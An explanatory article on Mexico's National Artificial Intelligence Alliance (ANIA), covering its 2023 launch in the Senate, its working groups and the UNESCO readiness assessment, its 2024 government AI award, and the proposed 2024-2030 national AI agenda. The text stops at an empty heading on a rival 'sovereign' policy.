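# Mexico's National Artificial Intelligence Alliance (ANIA)

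## What is ANIA, and why was it launched?

The Alianza Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial (ANIA, or National Artificial Intelligence Alliance) is a Mexican network of legislators, officials, companies, academics and civil society organisations that debates artificial intelligence and drafts policy proposals on it. Alejandra Lagunes Soto Ruíz, then a senator for the Green Party (PVEM), promoted the alliance and launched it in the Senate on 20 April 2023. Its stated aim is to "recognise and strengthen" Mexico's AI ecosystem and maintain an open dialogue about AI and its effects (ANIA's website, copied in Lagunes Soto Ruíz, 2023, *Proposición con punto de acuerdo*). In its first year, ANIA convened working groups and asked UNESCO to assess the country's readiness for AI. In May 2024, it presented a proposed national AI agenda for 2024-2030.

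ANIA is an alliance, not a state agency or a Senate commission, and its proposals are binding only if Congress passes them or the executive adopts them. It is easily mistaken for a Senate body because a sitting senator, Lagunes, led it and held its main events in the Senate. Chambers, a publisher of legal guides, says the Senate "created" ANIA. UNESCO (2024) more carefully calls Lagunes its "promoter". *Inteligencia artificial responsable* calls her its coordinator; the article is from Tec de Monterrey, a private university that takes part in the alliance. In August 2023, the news site Vocero reported that Lagunes described ANIA as a mechanism in which the legislature sits alongside the public, private, academic and social sectors.

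A public agency would have needed its own law. In October 2023, the Chamber of Deputies published a bill to create a Mexican Agency for the Development of Artificial Intelligence. According to the International Science Council (2025), the agency would have been a decentralised public entity with technical autonomy, federal funding and a 14-member governing board, and it would have written a national AI strategy. ANIA took on much of that task without the proposed agency's legal structure.

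ANIA's legal status remains undocumented. No decree, Senate resolution, articles of association, accounts or membership list have come to light, so nobody outside the alliance can say who paid for its staff, website or events. Available sources do show who worked with it on particular projects and who attended its events. Tec de Monterrey names Cisco, HP, Huawei, IBM, Intel, Meta and the National Autonomous University (UNAM) among those at ANIA's second national meeting, but their attendance does not show that they were members or gave money.

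### The strategy that lapsed

Mexico had started early. According to Apolitical's *Mexico the story and lessons behind Latin America's first AI strategy*, the federal government decided in 2017 to open a national conversation on AI, beginning with a study of the country's readiness. On 21 March 2018 two consultancies, Oxford Insights and C-Minds, presented the resulting report, which the British embassy had commissioned in cooperation with the Mexican government. Loyola (2023), a deputy for the National Action Party (PAN), lists the report's five areas in the preamble to an AI bill: government and public services, data and digital infrastructure, research and development, skills and education, and ethics and regulation. Among the report's recommendations, George Washington University's *Mexico AI Strategy* mentions an AI steering group, an Office for AI to support the work across departments,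 a national research centre and official AI certifications for civil servants.

The government's own strategy, IA-MX 2018, was more modest. As Lagunes Soto Ruíz summarises it, the government would set up a governance framework for dialogue between sectors, map industry's uses and needs, promote Mexico's leadership abroad and put the consultancies' recommendations out to public consultation. An AI subcommission, which the interministerial commission on electronic government approved on 30 April 2018, would then carry the work into the next administration. The presidential election was two months away, so the plan depended on the next government's support.

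The next government did not build on it. Lagunes, who had a stake in the earlier work because she headed the presidency's digital strategy office under President Enrique Peña Nieto, wrote in 2023 that Mexico's early studies and strategies had never become a government-wide policy. The Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington, also judged that efforts towards a national strategy had stalled, and cited Mexico's fall from 22nd to 68th place in Oxford Insights' index of government readiness for AI. The fall in rank overstates the decline, because Oxford Insights at first ranked only members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and later ranked most of the world. Still, it is hard to dispute that efforts stalled. *Inteligencia artificial y desarrollo en economías emergentes* (Martínez-Del Campo, Niño-Mendoza and Moreno-Brid, 2026) finds the same lack of continuity in Mexico's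 digital policy more widely.

Groups outside government tried to fill the gap before ANIA did. Nine institutions from different sectors founded a citizens' coalition, IA2030Mx, in 2018, and it published an agenda in 2020. The OECD's policy database lists this document as the *Mexican National AI Agenda* and describes it as an action plan for government, academia, civil society and industry. ANIA presented a different document in 2024, but slides from 2025 on the website of Secihti, the federal science ministry, mistakenly attach the acronym "ANIA" to the 2020 agenda. *CCE y Congreso crean Alianza Nacional Digital* (Simón, 2026) reports that Congress and the business council CCE launched a separate, similarly named body, the Alianza Nacional Digital, in September 2026.

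Although the gap had existed since 2018, the alliance appeared only in 2023. In an August 2024 speech, printed in IFT's *Memorias del Concurso Premios IA en Gobierno 2024*, Lagunes said that the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 had made AI easy for the general public to grasp. Governments everywhere then began to ask what to do with the technology, and she said Mexico could not be left behind in the debate. She also said that a new government and a new legislature were due in the autumn of 2024, and that the alliance meant to have a diagnosis and a proposed strategy ready for them by then. She wanted AI in the new government's National Development Plan, because political priority and budgets follow from that plan.

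### How Congress handles a proposal

Two kinds of text that legislators file are central to much of ANIA's history. One is a bill (*iniciativa*), which proposes to create or change a law. Under article 71 of the Constitution, the president, any deputy or senator, a state legislature or a large enough group of citizens may file one, and article 72 sets out the procedure that follows. Ruiz (2026), a senator for the governing party Morena, cites both articles as the basis of her bill for a national AI law. The presiding officers of the chamber send the bill to a committee and sometimes ask a second committee for its view. For example, an AI and robotics bill of May 2023 went to the deputies' science committee, with an opinion due from the budget committee, according to Cámara de Diputados' *Impulsa congresista iniciativa para expedir Ley de Regulación Ética* (2023). A bill can stop at the first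 committee, but if that committee reports favourably, the full chamber votes, and the other chamber then repeats the process. Once both chambers have approved the same text, the president publishes it as law or returns it with objections.

A *punto de acuerdo* is a nonbinding request from Congress for an authority to act or to report. A legislator proposes it, a committee gives its opinion, and the legislators vote. During recesses, the Permanent Commission, a body of 37 deputies and senators, handles these proposals, often in bulk. *Permanente aprobó exhortos de la Primera Comisión para diversas dependencias* (Paz, 2023) describes an August 2023 session in which the Commission approved eleven committee opinions in a single vote, on subjects from natural disasters to tobacco control.

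### March to May 2023

ANIA grew out of a public discussion on 15 March 2023, when the Senate's Science and Technology Commission brought legislators and specialists together to talk about the challenges, risks and opportunities of AI. Lagunes Soto Ruíz, whose account is the fullest, lists accountability, bias, privacy, education and work, and international cooperation among the subjects. Participants warned that criminals could use AI to write more convincing phishing messages, that AI still got facts wrong and so could spread disinformation, and that biased data could reinforce particular views on gender or politics. They also agreed that an AI policy would need good connectivity and education, and that Mexico first had to work out what role it wanted to play. The question of Mexico's role became the starting point for ANIA, which Lagunes launched five weeks later.

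On 30 May Lagunes proposed a *punto de acuerdo* asking the Permanent Commission to urge two federal executive bodies to report on the state of the 2018 strategy and update it where necessary. One was the presidency's digital strategy office, which she had once run, and the other was the interministerial commission on information technology and information security. Nearly three of the document's seven pages concern jobs. They summarise an early estimate that language models could affect at least a tenth of the tasks of some 80 per cent of US workers, and at least half the tasks of about 19 per cent. Lagunes offered no equivalent figures for Mexico, which suggests that the debate had little local evidence to draw on.

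Her list of legal advances since 2018 needs checking before anyone relies on it. She dates the federal law on personal data held by private parties to 2020, but Mexico enacted it in 2010, the year given in her own footnote. The law therefore cannot have resulted from the 2018 strategy. Her text and footnote also give different dates for the Citizen Trust Law.

No reply from either office has come to light, nor has any record that the Permanent Commission voted on the proposal, so it may never have been sent as a formal request. The update she asked for does not seem to have happened either. Secihti's slides cite UNESCO's 2024 finding that the country had no national AI strategy. In its assessment's acknowledgements, UNESCO thanked the federal government for its support and participation in UNESCO's forums, while it thanked Lagunes and the ANIA team for making the report happen. In 2025, ANIA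 itself named low federal participation as one of its obstacles, according to Mexico Business News' *Senate Receives ANIA Report on AI Governance, Proposals*.

### What the alliance did

Tec de Monterrey lists four lines of work: expert working groups, public awareness, documenting use cases, and international cooperation. The working groups contributed to the UNESCO assessment and the proposed agenda. The awareness work consisted of webinars and workshops. Vocero reported that at one session, on ethics and AI, on 19 July 2023, senators and academics discussed what a Mexican regulation should take into account. At another online forum that year, Lagunes announced the assessment with UNESCO. Vocero reported that Gabriela Ramos, then a senior UNESCO official, told the forum that Mexico had Latin America's third-highest score for technology, data and infrastructure but did worse on vision and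 governance, partly because it lacked a national strategy.

ANIA's international cooperation was mainly with UNESCO. It also began an analysis with the British embassy and AMCID, a Mexican academy of cybersecurity and digital law, according to the OECD database's page on *En miras hacia una Estrategia de IA en México*, the consultancies' 2018 report. The analysis was meant to promote technical exchange between Mexico and the UK and to update the picture of AI in Mexico. According to Tec de Monterrey, the alliance also had a larger ambition to create a regional bloc on AI.

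The main source on ANIA's training and use cases is *Caso de uso de ANIA México* (Martínez Pinto and González Zepeda, 2024), a report that CAF, the development bank of Latin America and the Caribbean, published in partnership with Microsoft. It credits ANIA's training programme, AcademIA, with more than 3,000 participants, and the alliance with documenting 14 AI projects in key sectors. The participant count does not show how many people finished the training, what they learned to do, or whether they were officials, students or company staff. Documenting a project does not mean that ANIA built or paid for it, or that it works. The report presents the alliance as a model for other countries, and one of its two authors, Cristina Martínez Pinto, also sat on the jury of an ANIA award in the same year, so it is not an outside evaluation.

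That award is much better documented. In 2024 ANIA ran a competition for AI in government with three partners: the telecommunications regulator at the time (IFT), the Latin American Internet Association (ALAI) and u-GOB, an outlet that covers government technology. According to IFT, the organisers emailed 81 institutions. The list of entries has 30 projects, several of them from the same institution, so fewer than 30 institutions registered, although IFT gives 30 as the number of institutions. Only 11 of the projects were already running, and the other 19 were plans.

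Between two and five judges scored each entry, working from documents, out of a maximum of 2,360 points. Results and impact counted for up to 650 points, innovation for 580, use of resources for 430, fit with government plans for 410 and number of users for 290. For the plans, judges scored the results that applicants expected. The four winners, which collected their prizes on 15 August 2024, were these:

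| Winner | Project | Stage | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office of Supreme Court justice Margarita Ríos Farjat | Plain summaries of court rulings ("Pregúntale a Sor Juana") | Running | 2,100 |
| State of Sinaloa | Automated cybersecurity with Darktrace's Antigena | Running | 2,170 |
| Colegio de Bachilleres | Analysis of student results and resources across 20 campuses | Planned | 2,155 |
| State of Michoacán, finance ministry | Digital assistants for public enquiries ("Axobot") | Planned | 2,207 |

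The highest-scoring winner was thus a system that its owner had not yet put into service. Sinaloa's entry was a commercial product that had spent about nine months learning the state network's normal traffic, so it demonstrates adoption more than local development. The ten judges included Lagunes and an IFT employee, both from organising bodies, and an employee of Amazon's cloud business. The entries are a useful record of what Mexican public bodies were trying in mid-2024, from aquifer management to the detection of diabetic eye disease. However, institutions chose whether to enter, so the entries are not a representative sample of the public sector, and nobody tested the systems.

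## Who took part in the working groups, and what did they find?

In June 2023, two months after its launch, ANIA asked UNESCO for technical help with an assessment of AI in Mexico. Officials, companies, academics and civil society groups then met in ANIA's working groups to discuss the subjects it would cover. The result was UNESCO's *Evaluación del estadío de preparación de la inteligencia artificial* (2024).

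### From the request to the conclusions

ANIA presented the plan at an event in the Senate on 2 August 2023. The guests named by Vocero include the chairs of both chambers' science committees, the president of INAI (then the data protection and transparency authority) and the acting president of the telecommunications regulator, but nobody from the federal executive.

The speakers already differed in tone. According to Vocero, Héctor Vasconcelos, who chaired the Senate's foreign relations committee, saw potentially unlimited benefits in AI but also "a danger to the continuity of civilisation". Senator Gustavo Madero acknowledged the public's fear that machines will replace people but argued that it shouldn't obstruct innovation. INAI's president, Blanca Lilia Ibarra, wanted her institute to have a central role in regulating AI and asked the senators to restore its quorum.

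UNESCO describes the call for participants as open, plural and transparent, but gives no date. The sessions ran through the last months of 2023. Vocero published its reports on the "fourth" and "sixth" tables on 28 November and 5 December. Its undated reports on innovation and industry are probably from October. Judging by the order of Vocero's posts, Lagunes presented the conclusions around January 2024. UNESCO's assessment mentions an event from March 2024, so she presented them before it was complete.

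The Senate spoke of six tables, while UNESCO counts 18, grouped under six themes. Both figures can be right, since Tec de Monterrey counts three working sessions, and three sessions on each of six themes would make 18. Vocero numbers the tables in the order in which ANIA had listed the themes in August: public policy and rights; education and labour markets; cybersecurity and risk management; gender, inclusion and social responsibility; infrastructure and data; and innovation and industry. The "sixth table" was therefore probably a session on the sixth theme. That theme had at least two sessions, because Vocero reports different speakers in the autumn and in December.

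UNESCO's other figure, more than 250, covers people and organisations that contributed "in very different ways", so it is not a count of working group participants.

### What the participants asked for

INAI made the most specific request on public policy and rights. Its director of regulation, Luis Ricardo Sánchez Hernández, said Congress had to reform the federal law on personal data held by private parties, Vocero reported. UNESCO supports his case in its assessment, where it notes that the law had had no major update since 2010, that companies may rely on tacit consent, and that people whose data a company misuses must prove the misuse.

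INAI's other aim is more transparency about the algorithms that companies use, but Mexico's trade agreement with the United States and Canada limits governments' power to make companies disclose source code and algorithms.

José Luis Ponce López of ANUIES, the national association of universities, spoke for higher education when Lagunes presented the conclusions. He wanted a robust legal framework and an education system that taught security, the environment and data privacy. According to Cámara de Diputados (2023), he had named more specific problems at a separate forum held by the deputies' science committee in October 2023: teachers' weak digital skills, poor infrastructure, and students' lack of devices and internet coverage.

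Speakers disagreed about AI's effect on jobs. At the August event, the chair of the Senate's science committee, Jorge Carlos Ramírez Marín, had warned that nobody had planned for the displacement of workers. Pamela Villareal, who runs the company OTIF, told the deputies' forum that AI does not take people's jobs but lets workers move from operational work into management.

María Elena Estavillo, a former telecommunications commissioner who heads the consultancy Centro-i, took up the same problem at ANIA's December session. She said Mexico had no strategy for preparing students for AI or retraining workers. According to Vocero, she also said that only 1 per cent of the population reported AI skills or AI-related work in 2022. But UNESCO's text shows that the figure refers to LinkedIn accounts, which most Mexican workers are unlikely to have.

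It is less clear who spoke at ANIA's sessions on cybersecurity, but the deputies' forum gives an idea of what specialists wanted at the time. One company founder called for legislation because online crime was evolving quickly. Another speaker wanted most of the investment to go into people and processes rather than technology, and a third asked for two-step authentication in government, financial, educational and medical systems.

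Mexico had no cybersecurity law, despite a cyberattack on the defence ministry in 2022. According to UNESCO, an April 2023 bill raised fears of censorship, invasion of privacy and military control of cybersecurity, and its sponsor asked to withdraw it in March 2024. The main disagreement on this theme was therefore over who would hold the new powers, since few people doubted that Mexico needed better protection.

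At the session on gender, inclusion and social responsibility, Lagunes said using AI in election campaigns was high-risk because it could distort reality "for better or worse" for candidates, Vocero reported. Mexico was about six months from a general election. She also wanted rules on the quality of the data the state feeds into AI systems and on the technology's environmental impact.

Other speakers at the session pressed for changes well beyond AI. Adriana Labardini, president of the organisation Conectadas, said that women held only 6 per cent of representation in business chambers and asked legislators to revive a bill on parity. Claudia May del Pozo, founder of the Eon Institute, wanted bills to bring more women into science, technology, engineering and mathematics.

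The deputies' forum is also the better guide to the arguments about infrastructure and data. Lagunes said there that Mexico would have to guarantee universal connectivity, digital inclusion and education before regulating AI. The lawyer Isabel Dávara named transparency and explainability (being able to say how an algorithm reaches a decision) as the two essential principles for a law. May del Pozo thought that checking the data for bias should come before either.

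Participants disagreed most sharply about innovation and industry. Vocero reported that at one session Daniel Soler de la Prada, president of the organisation Voces Unidas, said regulation would not slow innovation. He argued that rules would make AI viable as a business and that developers should accept whatever limits the authorities set. Isaac Alcalá of the competition authority, COFECE, spoke of self-regulation, with government, universities and industry cooperating on training. Manuel Pliego, Microsoft México's director of government affairs, emphasised AI's benefits for the country.

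According to Vocero, Madero asked how far government should control these tools and said he leaned towards leaving them to private companies. He also objected that the new federal science law put research under state control.

Nobody on either side is reported to have offered data on how regulation had affected Mexican companies. The closest thing to evidence was an account by José Luis Hernández, founder of White Bx Project, of trying to set up an AI company. He said the notary did not understand what he wanted, the tax authority had no category for the business, and the economy ministry did not know where to place it. This is one founder's experience, and the obstacle was an administration unprepared for AI companies rather than a law on AI. In December José Luis Hernández Sánchez, apparently the same man, asked for a specialised regulator.

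At the same session, Lagunes said a review of 16 other bills was under way, and that almost all those on AI would create offences or amend the criminal code. She thought Congress could fit such proposals into existing laws, and that the urgent step was constitutional reform. COFECE's commissioner José Eduardo Mendoza cautioned that Mexico could not set rules independently of other countries. Lagunes wanted a "Mexican regulatory model" that drew on foreign experience.

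She grouped the conclusions into ethics, human rights and innovation. Ethics covered responsibility, algorithmic transparency and human supervision. Human rights included equal access, privacy, indigenous languages and neurorights, which are proposed rights to protect mental privacy and brain data. For innovation, she asked for a budget and political priority "at the highest level". Vocero's account of the conclusions mentions neither AI in elections nor Madero's preference for private leadership.

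### How the UNESCO assessment worked

UNESCO's Readiness Assessment Methodology (RAM) is meant to show how well prepared a country is to use AI ethically, and where its laws, institutions or data fall short. It is designed for countries that adopted UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on the ethics of AI. The assessors examine five dimensions: legal and regulatory, sociocultural, scientific and educational, economic, and technical and infrastructural. They then describe the country's strengths and gaps and make recommendations.

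A four-person team from Centro-i applied the method in Mexico, with Estavillo as lead expert. They reviewed laws and policies and gathered figures from official statistics, surveys and international indices. Because much of the evidence comes from published material, it is hard to tell which findings the working groups supplied. Estavillo's figures from the December session reappear in the assessment, which suggests that participants were being told the diagnosis as well as contributing to it.

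The table gives some of the main findings that UNESCO published, mostly for 2021 to 2023.

| Dimension | Strengths | Gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Legal and regulatory | Second of 138 countries for its law on access to public information | No AI strategy; no federal budget items specifically for AI; no digital policy in 20 of 32 states |
| Sociocultural | 65% of Mexicans surveyed expected AI to change their lives for the better | 62.3% of rural people used the internet, against 83.8% of urban people |
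| Scientific and educational | Mexico and Brazil together held 95% of the region's AI patents | Research and development spending of 0.28% of GDP, against 0.56% in Latin America and the Caribbean and 2.72% in the OECD |
| Economic | US$266 million of venture capital for AI in 2022 | AI skills at 49% of the OECD average; no strategy for changes in the labour market |
| Technical and infrastructural | At least 3G mobile coverage for 93.3% of the population | One supercomputer; fixed broadband at 60.71 Mbps, against an OECD average of 119 |

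Good laws have often not led to good practice. Mexico's law on access to information ranks near the top worldwide, yet 76.3 per cent of the 1,365 public bodies in a 2021 study published no open data. Other findings bear directly on the working groups' concerns. Women made up 32 per cent of graduates in science, technology, engineering and mathematics in 2023. Mexico recognises 68 indigenous languages, but little digital text exists in them for AI systems to learn from.

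UNESCO gives the same density, 0.28 per million inhabitants, for Mexico's 36 certified data centres and for all 166 of its data centres. The second figure should be about 1.3, given a population of about 130 million.

In her foreword, UNESCO's Gabriela Ramos also takes a side in the dispute over innovation, calling responsible regulation "totally consistent" with innovation and economic growth. UNESCO's recommendation is based on that premise, which the assessment did not test.

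### Mexico in the Latin American AI Index

The assessment compares Mexico with the region using the Latin American AI Index (ILIA), which Chile's national AI centre leads. In the 2023 edition, Mexico scored 2.78 out of 100 for vision and institutions, against a regional average of 33.68. On the narrower indicator for an AI strategy, it scored 8.33 against an average of 35.41. UNESCO was one of the organisations behind the index, so these scores don't independently confirm its own diagnosis.

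ILIA's *México* shows that Mexico scored 0 for vision and institutions in 2024, when the regional average was 26.7. Mexico scored 0 again in the latest edition, against an average of 37.51, according to Soto, Durán and colleagues (2026) in *Índice Latinoamericano de Inteligencia Artificial (ILIA) 2025*. Changes in method make exact comparisons between editions unsafe, but the basic finding is still that Mexico has no national AI strategy and no institution dedicated to AI.

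Mexico lacks direction from the state on AI but performs better in other areas. Its total score in the latest edition was 47.03, above the regional average of 42.98, which placed it eighth of 19 countries. Soto and colleagues rank it first for AI in industry and third for research, development and adoption.

Mexico scored 0 in the same edition for society's involvement in AI policy, against a regional average of 32.89, even though ANIA had brought more than 250 people and organisations into its process. This is probably because the index measures participation in an official strategy, and Mexico did not have one.

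### How representative was the process?

UNESCO says the working groups included legislators, federal and state officials, autonomous bodies, academics, experts, companies, business associations and civil society organisations. It publishes no list of names or breakdown by sector, so outsiders cannot check how evenly the sectors were represented. An open call also favours people who already follow the subject and have time to attend.

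Vocero's five reports on the working groups and their conclusions offer a rough check. Besides Lagunes, they name about 14 speakers:

- five from civil society organisations, research institutes and consultancies
- three from autonomous regulators (two from COFECE and one from INAI)
- two independent specialists or founders
- one each from a large technology company (Microsoft), a university association, the Senate and the National Lottery, a federal body.

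By this count, large technology companies did not dominate the discussion, but the 14 people counted are a small part of the total, and a reporter chose whom to quote. Big companies also had other ways to reach the alliance, such as its second national meeting. No published record shows which proposals came from companies, so their influence on the results is impossible to measure.

Civil society took part mostly through professional and expert organisations. Vocero names no speaker from a trade union or an indigenous organisation, although jobs and indigenous languages were both on the agenda. Estavillo's several roles also narrowed the range of views. According to Vocero, she spoke at ANIA's ethics webinar in July 2023. She later led the assessment and presented its figures at a working group.

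The federal government's weak presence mattered most, because only the executive could adopt a national strategy. The only federal official Vocero names from outside the autonomous regulators is Jorge Alejandro Peralta, the lottery's technology director, who spoke about science education. His office had no responsibility for AI policy. The presidency's digital strategy office and the interministerial commission on information technology did, but no one from either is among the named speakers. UNESCO's assessment concludes that securing firm support from the federal administration is one of the main challenges ahead.

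The government also had contact with several AI experts it had nominated to the Global Partnership on AI, an international forum. Some of them worked with a second group of Mexican specialists on a separate set of policy recommendations, which Ricaurte, Cortés and colleagues (2024) published that August, three months after ANIA presented its own.

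## What did ANIA propose?

Lagunes presented ANIA's *Propuesta de Agenda Nacional de la Inteligencia Artificial para México 2024-2030* (the Agenda) in the Senate on 15 May 2024, less than three weeks before the general election. ANIA wrote it for the next administration to use in its National Development Plan and National Digital Strategy.

The OECD lists ANIA as the Agenda's coordinator, in collaboration with UNESCO. Robles Belmont and Sued (2026) study the Agenda in *Imaginarios de la Inteligencia Artificial en México*, and their bibliography lists nine authors for it, with Lagunes first, and ANIA as publisher. Press coverage confused the authorship. Mexico Business News' *INAI Launches Agenda to Position Mexico as AI Governance Leader* (2024) credits INAI, the data protection authority, whose commissioners Blanca Ibarra and Josefina Román led the presentation.

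The Agenda is a proposal that Mexico did not enact. Galicia Abogados' *National Artificial Intelligence Agenda for Mexico 2024-2030* (2024), a notice the law firm published in May, correctly calls it a proposal. *Mexico Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by García Giorganaa, Careaga and colleagues at the same firm, incorrectly says that Mexico "enacted" it.

García Giorganaa and colleagues nevertheless give the fullest summary of the Agenda, and most of the detail below comes from them rather than from the Agenda itself. One of them, Xavier Careaga, helped draft the Agenda, so their summary is a good guide to what ANIA recommended but not an independent judgement of the Agenda's quality.

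### Fifty-four recommendations

The Agenda has eight public policy recommendations, with 56 actions to implement them, as well as 29 recommendations on regulation, 14 on governance and three on evaluation indicators, according to Mexico Business News. ANIA adopted the OECD's definition of AI as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions that can influence physical or virtual environments. This definition is broad enough to cover a bank's credit-scoring model as well as a chatbot.

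García Giorganaa and colleagues list these public policy recommendations:

- build AI policy into larger plans, such as the UN's Sustainable Development Goals for 2030
- prepare young people for jobs that involve AI
- train and retrain workers while guaranteeing their employment rights
- invest more in research and development of emerging technologies
- develop systems for managing cybersecurity risks
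- protect human rights and minorities when organisations develop and use AI
- invest in digital public infrastructure.

The list has seven items, so the lawyers either merged two of the eight recommendations or left one out. Robles Belmont and Sued add some of the actions ANIA wanted: AI in the curriculum at every level of education, training in social and emotional as well as digital skills, centres of excellence in AI, more open-source software and investment in telecommunications networks. ANIA also wanted Mexico to measure and reduce the environmental effects of data centres.

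The published summaries don't include the three indicators, a cost or a timetable. Without them, a future government could claim to be following the Agenda after doing very little.

### Which rules would change?

The regulatory part is the longest. ANIA recommended new rules or amendments on personal data, copyright and other intellectual property, neurorights, cybersecurity, data centres, cloud computing, and the certification of software and hardware. García Giorganaa and colleagues explain that copyright is included because current law does not always make clear who the author or owner of an AI-generated work is, and because the rules on derivative works are also hard to apply.

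Two recommendations would shape all the others. The first is to regulate by level of risk, with stricter requirements for systems that can do more harm. The second is to introduce rules gradually and flexibly, with room for companies to write and police their own standards (self-regulation) or share that work with the authorities (co-regulation). These recommendations accommodate both sides of the working groups' argument over regulation but do not settle it, because the outcome depends on which uses count as high-risk and whether companies could regulate themselves in those cases too. García Giorganaa and colleagues do not report which uses ANIA considered high-risk.

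ANIA also wanted to strengthen the judiciary and the regulators for data protection, consumer protection, telecommunications, competition, copyright and elections. According to García Giorganaa and colleagues, most of Mexico's regulators took part in the public discussions around the Agenda, so the participants included some of the bodies that stood to gain. The recommendation is still reasonable, because a duty to explain an algorithm's decision is of little use if nobody at the regulator can assess the explanation.

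### A digital agency, and possibly an ethics committee

The main governance proposal is a National Digital Agency with an AI office that would coordinate all government agencies' work on AI, including their approach to ethics. García Giorganaa and colleagues mention no power to inspect companies, fine them or take a system off the market. They also don't say whether the agency would answer to the president or have legal autonomy.

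The evidence for an ethics committee is much weaker, and the committee is best treated as a reported idea until the Agenda's wording confirms it. *Por un marco regulatorio ético de la Inteligencia Artificial* (2024), a short comparison of European and Mexican rules, reports that the Agenda proposed both the agency and an ethics committee to supervise AI, but does not detail the powers of either. García Giorganaa and colleagues do not mention the committee. Supervising AI would be a much larger job than coordinating ministries, and would require a law defining whom the committee could supervise and what it could order them to do.

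The October 2023 bill had already proposed an agency for AI alone. Energía Debate's *Propone embajada británica creación de una agencia de inteligencia artificial en México* reports that the British embassy recommended an agency for digital development, innovation and AI, closely linked to the National Digital Strategy. ANIA's proposal is closer to that of the embassy, with which it had begun a joint analysis. An AI office inside a general digital agency could influence how every ministry buys and uses software, but it would also have to compete with the agency's other work for money and attention.

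### Neurorights, cybersecurity and sandboxes

ANIA formed technical subgroups on neurorights, cybersecurity and regulatory sandboxes. Their membership and any separate reports are hard to find, so the Agenda is the main source on their work.

Neurorights are the most speculative of the three. They would apply, for example, when a company sells a headset that records brain signals and uses the recordings to estimate the wearer's attention. ANIA asked for rules on the subject, but the summaries do not show whether it wanted a new constitutional right or an amendment to an ordinary law, such as the personal data law. A constitutional right would bind every later law but be much harder to pass.

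On cybersecurity, ANIA proposed risk management, public awareness campaigns, principles for developing new technologies securely, and controlled spaces for testing. García Giorganaa and colleagues point out that a cybersecurity law would also be very important for people harmed by defective AI systems. The summaries do not show who would hold the new powers, the main dispute over the earlier cybersecurity bill.

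The sandbox connects most of ANIA's other proposals, and it shows how much ANIA left for later. In a sandbox, a company tests a product on a limited number of real users while an authority supervises and relaxes or adapts some rules. This lets the company find out whether its product works before paying for full compliance, and the authority can see what goes wrong before writing permanent rules.

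A start-up might want to test software that looks for diabetic eye disease in patients' retinal photographs, a use that appeared among the entries for ANIA's 2024 award. Mexico has no AI law for the sandbox to relax, but García Giorganaa and colleagues identify several existing laws that would apply. The personal data law requires the start-up to keep patients' data secure, consumer law may give patients a claim if the product is defective, and health regulation controls who may provide care and how.

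The summaries don't identify which authority would run the test. The proposed AI office is an obvious candidate, but a coordinating office could not by itself waive rules that health or data protection authorities enforce. If each regulator instead ran a sandbox for its own sector, the start-up would need permission from at least two of them, causing the kind of delay a sandbox is supposed to avoid.

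Who could enter the sandbox depends on its purpose, and the descriptions of ANIA's work suggest more than one. OECD's *Alianza Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial* presents the sandbox as a flexible way to deal with AI's technical, legal and ethical implications. Robles Belmont and Sued describe test spaces for innovation in cybersecurity, and also link a test bed with looser rules to the Agenda's aim of attracting private capital. A cybersecurity sandbox would exclude the eye software. If the aim were investment, large companies might get priority over a start-up. A sandbox meant to answer legal questions should admit difficult cases, whoever brings them.

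A regulator could reasonably relax some rules, such as those requiring paperwork before a small trial. Relaxing the rules on patients' consent and data security would be much harder to justify. The regulator would probably need a new law to suspend any duty set by an act of Congress.

It is also unclear who would pay if the software missed a case and a patient lost their sight. Under current law the patient would have to prove a breach of the law or negligence, actual damage, and a direct link between the two. García Giorganaa and colleagues found no Mexican case law on how to divide liability for AI between developers and users, and no specialised AI insurance on the market. A sandbox would need rules on compensation, how long a test may last and what happens to the product afterwards. The summaries contain no such rules, so ANIA's proposal is better understood as a request for someone to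 design a sandbox.

### How close is the Agenda to UNESCO's advice?

UNESCO launched its assessment on 3 July 2024, seven weeks after the Senate presentation. UNESCO acknowledges that its method had already guided the drafting of the Agenda. The two documents therefore agree partly because they come from the same process, and their agreement is not independent support for either.

UNESCO arranges its recommendations in four steps:

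| UNESCO's step | Nearest match in the Agenda |
|---|---|
| Map the AI ecosystem | A mapping exercise, as one of the recommended actions |
| Build the legal framework | 29 regulatory recommendations, with rules by level of risk |
| Design the institutions | A National Digital Agency with an AI office, and stronger regulators |
| Issue a national strategy | AI in the National Development Plan and the National Digital Strategy |

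UNESCO divides the strategy itself into cybersecurity; ethics, responsibility and inclusion; education and retraining; and infrastructure. All four subjects appear in the Agenda.

UNESCO, however, puts the map first so that the laws and institutions can respond to what the country has. ANIA recommended the map and the laws in the same document. Robles Belmont and Sued say the Agenda is vague about what Mexico might use AI for because nobody has yet mapped the local ecosystem. ANIA had a practical reason not to wait for the map, since the new government would soon start writing its development plan.

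The documents may also differ on whether Mexico should have a separate AI strategy. UNESCO wants Mexico to issue a national AI strategy and integrate it into the National Development Plan. Robles Belmont and Sued read the Agenda as placing AI under the wider digital strategy, without a separate strategic vision, but Galicia Abogados says the Agenda addresses the possible creation of an AI strategy. If Robles Belmont and Sued are right, AI would be one part of a plan that also covers broadband and online paperwork.

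UNESCO is more specific on some public services. It recommends a single digital identity system under an autonomous body, an open data policy that goes beyond open government, and a list of critical assets and services with plans to prevent and detect attacks on them. The summaries of the Agenda mention neither the identity system nor the list.

### Would Mexico build AI or only adopt it?

Robles Belmont and Sued, two researchers at UNAM, wrote the most developed academic criticism of the Agenda. They compared it with two OECD reports, one from 2023 on national computing capacity and one from 2024 on AI's future risks and benefits. They looked at each document's general approach, treatment of infrastructure, view of the state's role in investment, and plans for limiting harm.

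Robles Belmont and Sued's main finding is that ANIA treats AI more as a technology for Mexico to adopt than as one to develop. In the OECD reports, the state actively helps pay for the large-scale computing needed to train the most capable models. In the Agenda, the state mostly brings public and private investors together, and large computing facilities are not a priority. Robles Belmont and Sued conclude that this would make it easier for foreign capital to enter than for Mexico to build its own scientific capacity. They also criticise ANIA for relying more on awareness and media literacy than on regulation, and for proposing to monitor data centres' environmental effects without promoting renewable energy or restricting construction where resources are scarce.

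The point about computing is persuasive, since UNESCO's assessment found only one supercomputer in the country. But the comparison exaggerates the contrast, because a report on computing capacity will naturally cover hardware in more detail than a general agenda will. The claim about regulation is hard to reconcile with 29 regulatory recommendations, unless most of them are voluntary. Robles Belmont and Sued themselves report that ANIA called for more research spending, centres of excellence and greater technological sovereignty. Those aims suggest that ANIA favoured local development, even if it did not explain how the state would pay for it.

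### The rival "sovereign" policy

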